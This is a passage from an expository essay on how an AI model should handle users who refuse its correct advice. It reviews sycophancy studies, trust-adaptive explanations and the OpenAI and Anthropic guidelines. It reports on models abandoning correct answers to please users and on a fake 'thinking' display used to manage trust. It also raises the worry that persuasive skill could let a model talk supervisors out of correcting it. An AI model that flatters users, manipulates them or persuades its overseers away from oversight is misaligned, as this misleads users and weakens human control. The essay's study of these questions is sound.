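The experiment would have to be large, because only cases where the person and the AI disagree show how well people judge advice. Suppose doctors and the AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently. In 100 cases, the AI alone is right in 16 and the doctor alone in 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *d′* from 0.43 to 0.90, the researchers would need about 1,700 decisions in each group. To detect a rise of 0.2, they would need about 9,000, and more in practice because each doctor makes many of the decisions. Bansal and colleagues collected roughly 5,000 per group for each set of reviews, so they could easily have missed a rise of 0.2.

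## What an AI model should do when its correct advice is refused

Unlike a mammography alert or a heat map, a language model can reply when a doctor disagrees with it, so the first refusal doesn't have to be final. The model might clear up a misunderstanding, mention evidence it had left out or find its own mistake. It might also drop a correct answer just because the doctor disagreed, or keep arguing until the doctor gives in.

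The model can't be certain that its advice is correct, and the user's objection is some evidence that it isn't. How strong that evidence is depends on how accurate the user is. In the earlier examples, the machine was right in most of its disagreements with the person who was 70% accurate, so a model in that position should become less sure of its answer but keep it. The machine was wrong more often than right when it disagreed with the person who was 90% accurate, so a model should usually defer to a user like that.

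It also matters whether the objection gives the model new information. A doctor might mention an allergy missing from the patient's notes, or might just say "I don't think so" for the third time. The model has to decide whether to accept the objection. It can give way too often or too rarely, and it can be good or bad at telling which objections are right.

### Three replies to one objection

Suppose a shop manager has cut a price by 20% for a sale and asks an AI model what increase will restore the old price. The model correctly answers 25%. The manager replies that it must be 20%, because that is how much the price came down.

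If the model apologised and agreed, the manager would set the wrong price, probably with more confidence than before. In the trivia tournaments described earlier, teams were much less likely to accept a correct suggestion when an AI agent had agreed with their wrong answer.

The model could instead insist that the answer is definitely 25% and that many people get this wrong. Both statements are true, but they don't help the manager tell whether the answer is correct, because a model that had wrongly calculated 24% could insist on it in the same way.

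A third reply would be to suggest trying both answers on a price of £100. The sale price is £80. Adding 20% to that gives £96, and adding 25% gives £100. The manager can check this in seconds without trusting the model, and would also catch a wrong answer such as 24%, which gives £99.20.

To see how much the choice of reply could matter, take users who at first accept 34% of correct contested advice and 20% of incorrect contested advice, as before. Suppose that giving way leaves all their refusals in place, and that forceful repetition reverses half of them, whether the model is right or wrong. A check reverses half when the model is right and a tenth when it is wrong. (These rates of reversal are invented for illustration.)

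| Model's reply to a refusal | User 70% accurate, model 85% | User 90% accurate, model 85% | User 70% accurate, faulty model 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 76.6% | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Repeats its answer with more force | 80.8% | 87.6% | 65.3% |
| Offers a check | 84.1% | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Forceful repetition, like a persuasive explanation, helps only when the model is more accurate than the user. The check does best in all three columns only because we assumed it works better for correct advice than for incorrect advice.

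Many disagreements can't be settled so decisively. Suppose a model flags a shadow on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour, but the doctor thinks it is an old scar. The model could ask whether the patient has an earlier X-ray, which the doctor can get and the model can't. If the shadow looked the same two years ago, the doctor is probably right, and if it is new, the model's warning deserves more attention. When there is nothing to check, as with a proposal whose results won't be known for years, the model can still say how sure it is and suggest asking a second person.

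### Models that give way too easily

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases, and an incorrect answer to a correct one in 43.5%. The researchers count both as sycophancy, although users would want the second kind of change. Challenges that included citations were the most likely to make the models abandon correct answers.

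Those models date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different now. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran et al., 2025) included a newer model, Gemma 3. The models it tested tended to stick with their first answers, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. People usually give too little weight to a machine's contrary advice, so when a person and a model like these disagree, they are likely to settle on the person's answer, whether or not it is right.

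Sycophancy also varies by subject. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 about people who ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these subjects as exceptions. Few of these conversations can have had one correct answer, so the figures measure a tendency to please, not how often Claude drops a correct diagnosis.

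Making a model less willing to change its answer when a user objects would lead it to abandon fewer correct answers, but also to keep more mistakes. In *SycEval*, most of the changed answers went from wrong to right. A developer therefore has to measure separately how a model responds to valid and invalid objections.

### Longer answers and greater confidence

A model that stands by its advice may reply with a longer argument. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

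The researchers also changed the wording of the explanations to match how confident the model was. People then estimated the model's accuracy better and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. So a model that answers an objection with three more paragraphs may persuade the user without giving any new evidence. Saying "I'm only fairly sure" can help the user judge the answer, but only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

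### Explaining only when trust is low

A model could also choose when to explain. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested explanations that appeared only when a user's trust was low. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants first answered on their own, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

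Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

In one condition, participants saw a supporting explanation only if their last trust rating was 4 or less. GPT-4o wrote these three- or four-sentence explanations. When trust was low, under-reliance was 13–31% lower and accuracy was 10–19% higher than among people who never saw explanations. The sum of under-reliance and over-reliance was also 9–38% lower, so any increase in over-reliance must have been smaller than the decrease in under-reliance.

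Showing the explanations every time worked less well and made doctors less accurate. In one version of the science task, it increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw explanations every time saw many misleading ones and stopped believing the explanations.

When participants had rated their trust at 9 or 10, the system did the opposite and gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. The researchers then tried both methods together with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The figures cover only cases where people had first disagreed with the model.

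| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice refused when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Incorrect advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

At these moments, the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate widened from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Some of the increase could come from moving very trusting and very distrustful people towards a neutral threshold, which widens the gap even if they get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. But the gap nearly doubled, which suggests that people also got better at judging the advice. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

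Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments may have come from extra time to think rather than from the explanations. Participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, and a forced ten-second pause without any explanation reduced inappropriate reliance at high trust. The explanations could also change people's later trust ratings, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people despite random assignment.

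Using the method outside an experiment would also be hard, because people don't normally rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to estimate trust from how earlier cases had gone, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings. The experiments also relied on telling people the outcome after every case.

Choosing what to show users based on their trust is also a step towards managing them. When their trust was low, people saw only reasons to accept the advice. In another test, the system displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds while doing no extra reasoning, and this delay did not reduce inappropriate reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

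### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version, from 2024. Taken literally, that default would stop a model from correcting the shop manager. In 2025 OpenAI revised the document to make its models less agreeable. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's aim for them to behave like "a firm sounding board".

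The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2026, has five main values. One is honesty, including about what the model is unsure of. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively by default. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), it can take a side if a user asks, but it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

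Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to refused advice. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond if they had information they lack, saw consequences they overlooked or had more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

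In the shop manager's case, the model would offer the calculation and then help set whichever price the manager chooses. The manager may prefer £96 because a price just under £100 might sell better, in which case rejecting the model's figure isn't a mistake.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this deference by arguing that the company would have too much power if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society. It would then be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. This is a good reason to defer to people on questions of value, but a weaker one when the dispute is over a fact, such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage.

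The risk of physical harm can justify speaking up without being asked. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a model watching live video. The model should warn a person working under unstable scaffolding, but if someone leaves a pan on the stove, it should say nothing until there is smoke. In another example, a stranger is lingering outside a user's home. The model should advise the user to call the emergency services, but it would be overstepping if it called the police itself.

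Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Claude should express disagreement honestly, even when it is unwelcome, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It may try to change someone's mind with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it was influencing them, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign. The £100 calculation would pass that test, but the false "thinking" message probably would not.

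Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as training a model's judgement through principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. He complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Published rules describe what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, so neither document is evidence of what a model will do when a user rejects a correct answer.

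### How far a model may press its case

The argument for pressing harder is that most refusals may be mistakes. When the user in the main example refuses the model's advice, the model is right about 67% of the time. If the model's accuracy rose to 95% and the user's habits stayed the same, the model would be right in 87% of refusals. A model that mentions its concern once and then goes along with the user would leave most of those mistakes uncorrected.

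Respect for autonomy is also a weaker reason for silence when someone else bears the risk. An adult who ignores advice about their own diet accepts the consequences, but a patient whose doctor rejects a correct warning hasn't accepted the risk and may never learn about the warning. Someone who takes this view could reasonably want the model to repeat the warning and ask for a second opinion, even if that annoys the doctor.

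The main argument against pressing is that a model that is good at getting users to accept its advice will also get them to accept bad advice. The faulty model in the table lowers the user's accuracy by about five points when it presses its case. Deliberate misuse could do far more damage, as in the experiment where a model given harmful instructions steered physicians towards harmful decisions. Because the same model may advise many people, one fault could mislead them all in the same way.

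Persuasive skill could weaken human control of the model. OpenAI's current rules require its models to support people's attempts to oversee, correct and shut them down, and to be open about any disagreement. But a model that has learned to talk users out of their objections might be able to do the same to its supervisors. Developers could encourage persuasive skill by accident if they rewarded a model whenever a user accepted its advice, since length and confident wording may win acceptance as easily as evidence does.

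Both sides could accept a model that presses the user to run a check, because the check has a good chance of showing the user that the model is right if it is, and may expose the error if it is wrong. A model could therefore press a doctor firmly to look again at a marked region or find the earlier X-ray, but push much less for its diagnosis.

If no check exists to settle the dispute and a mistake could be serious, the model could ask for a second person, who should see both the doctor's reasons and the model's. This takes time, and if the model asks too often, doctors will ignore its requests as they ignore other alerts. A hospital would have to decide when the model should ask, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how often the model's past warnings had been right.
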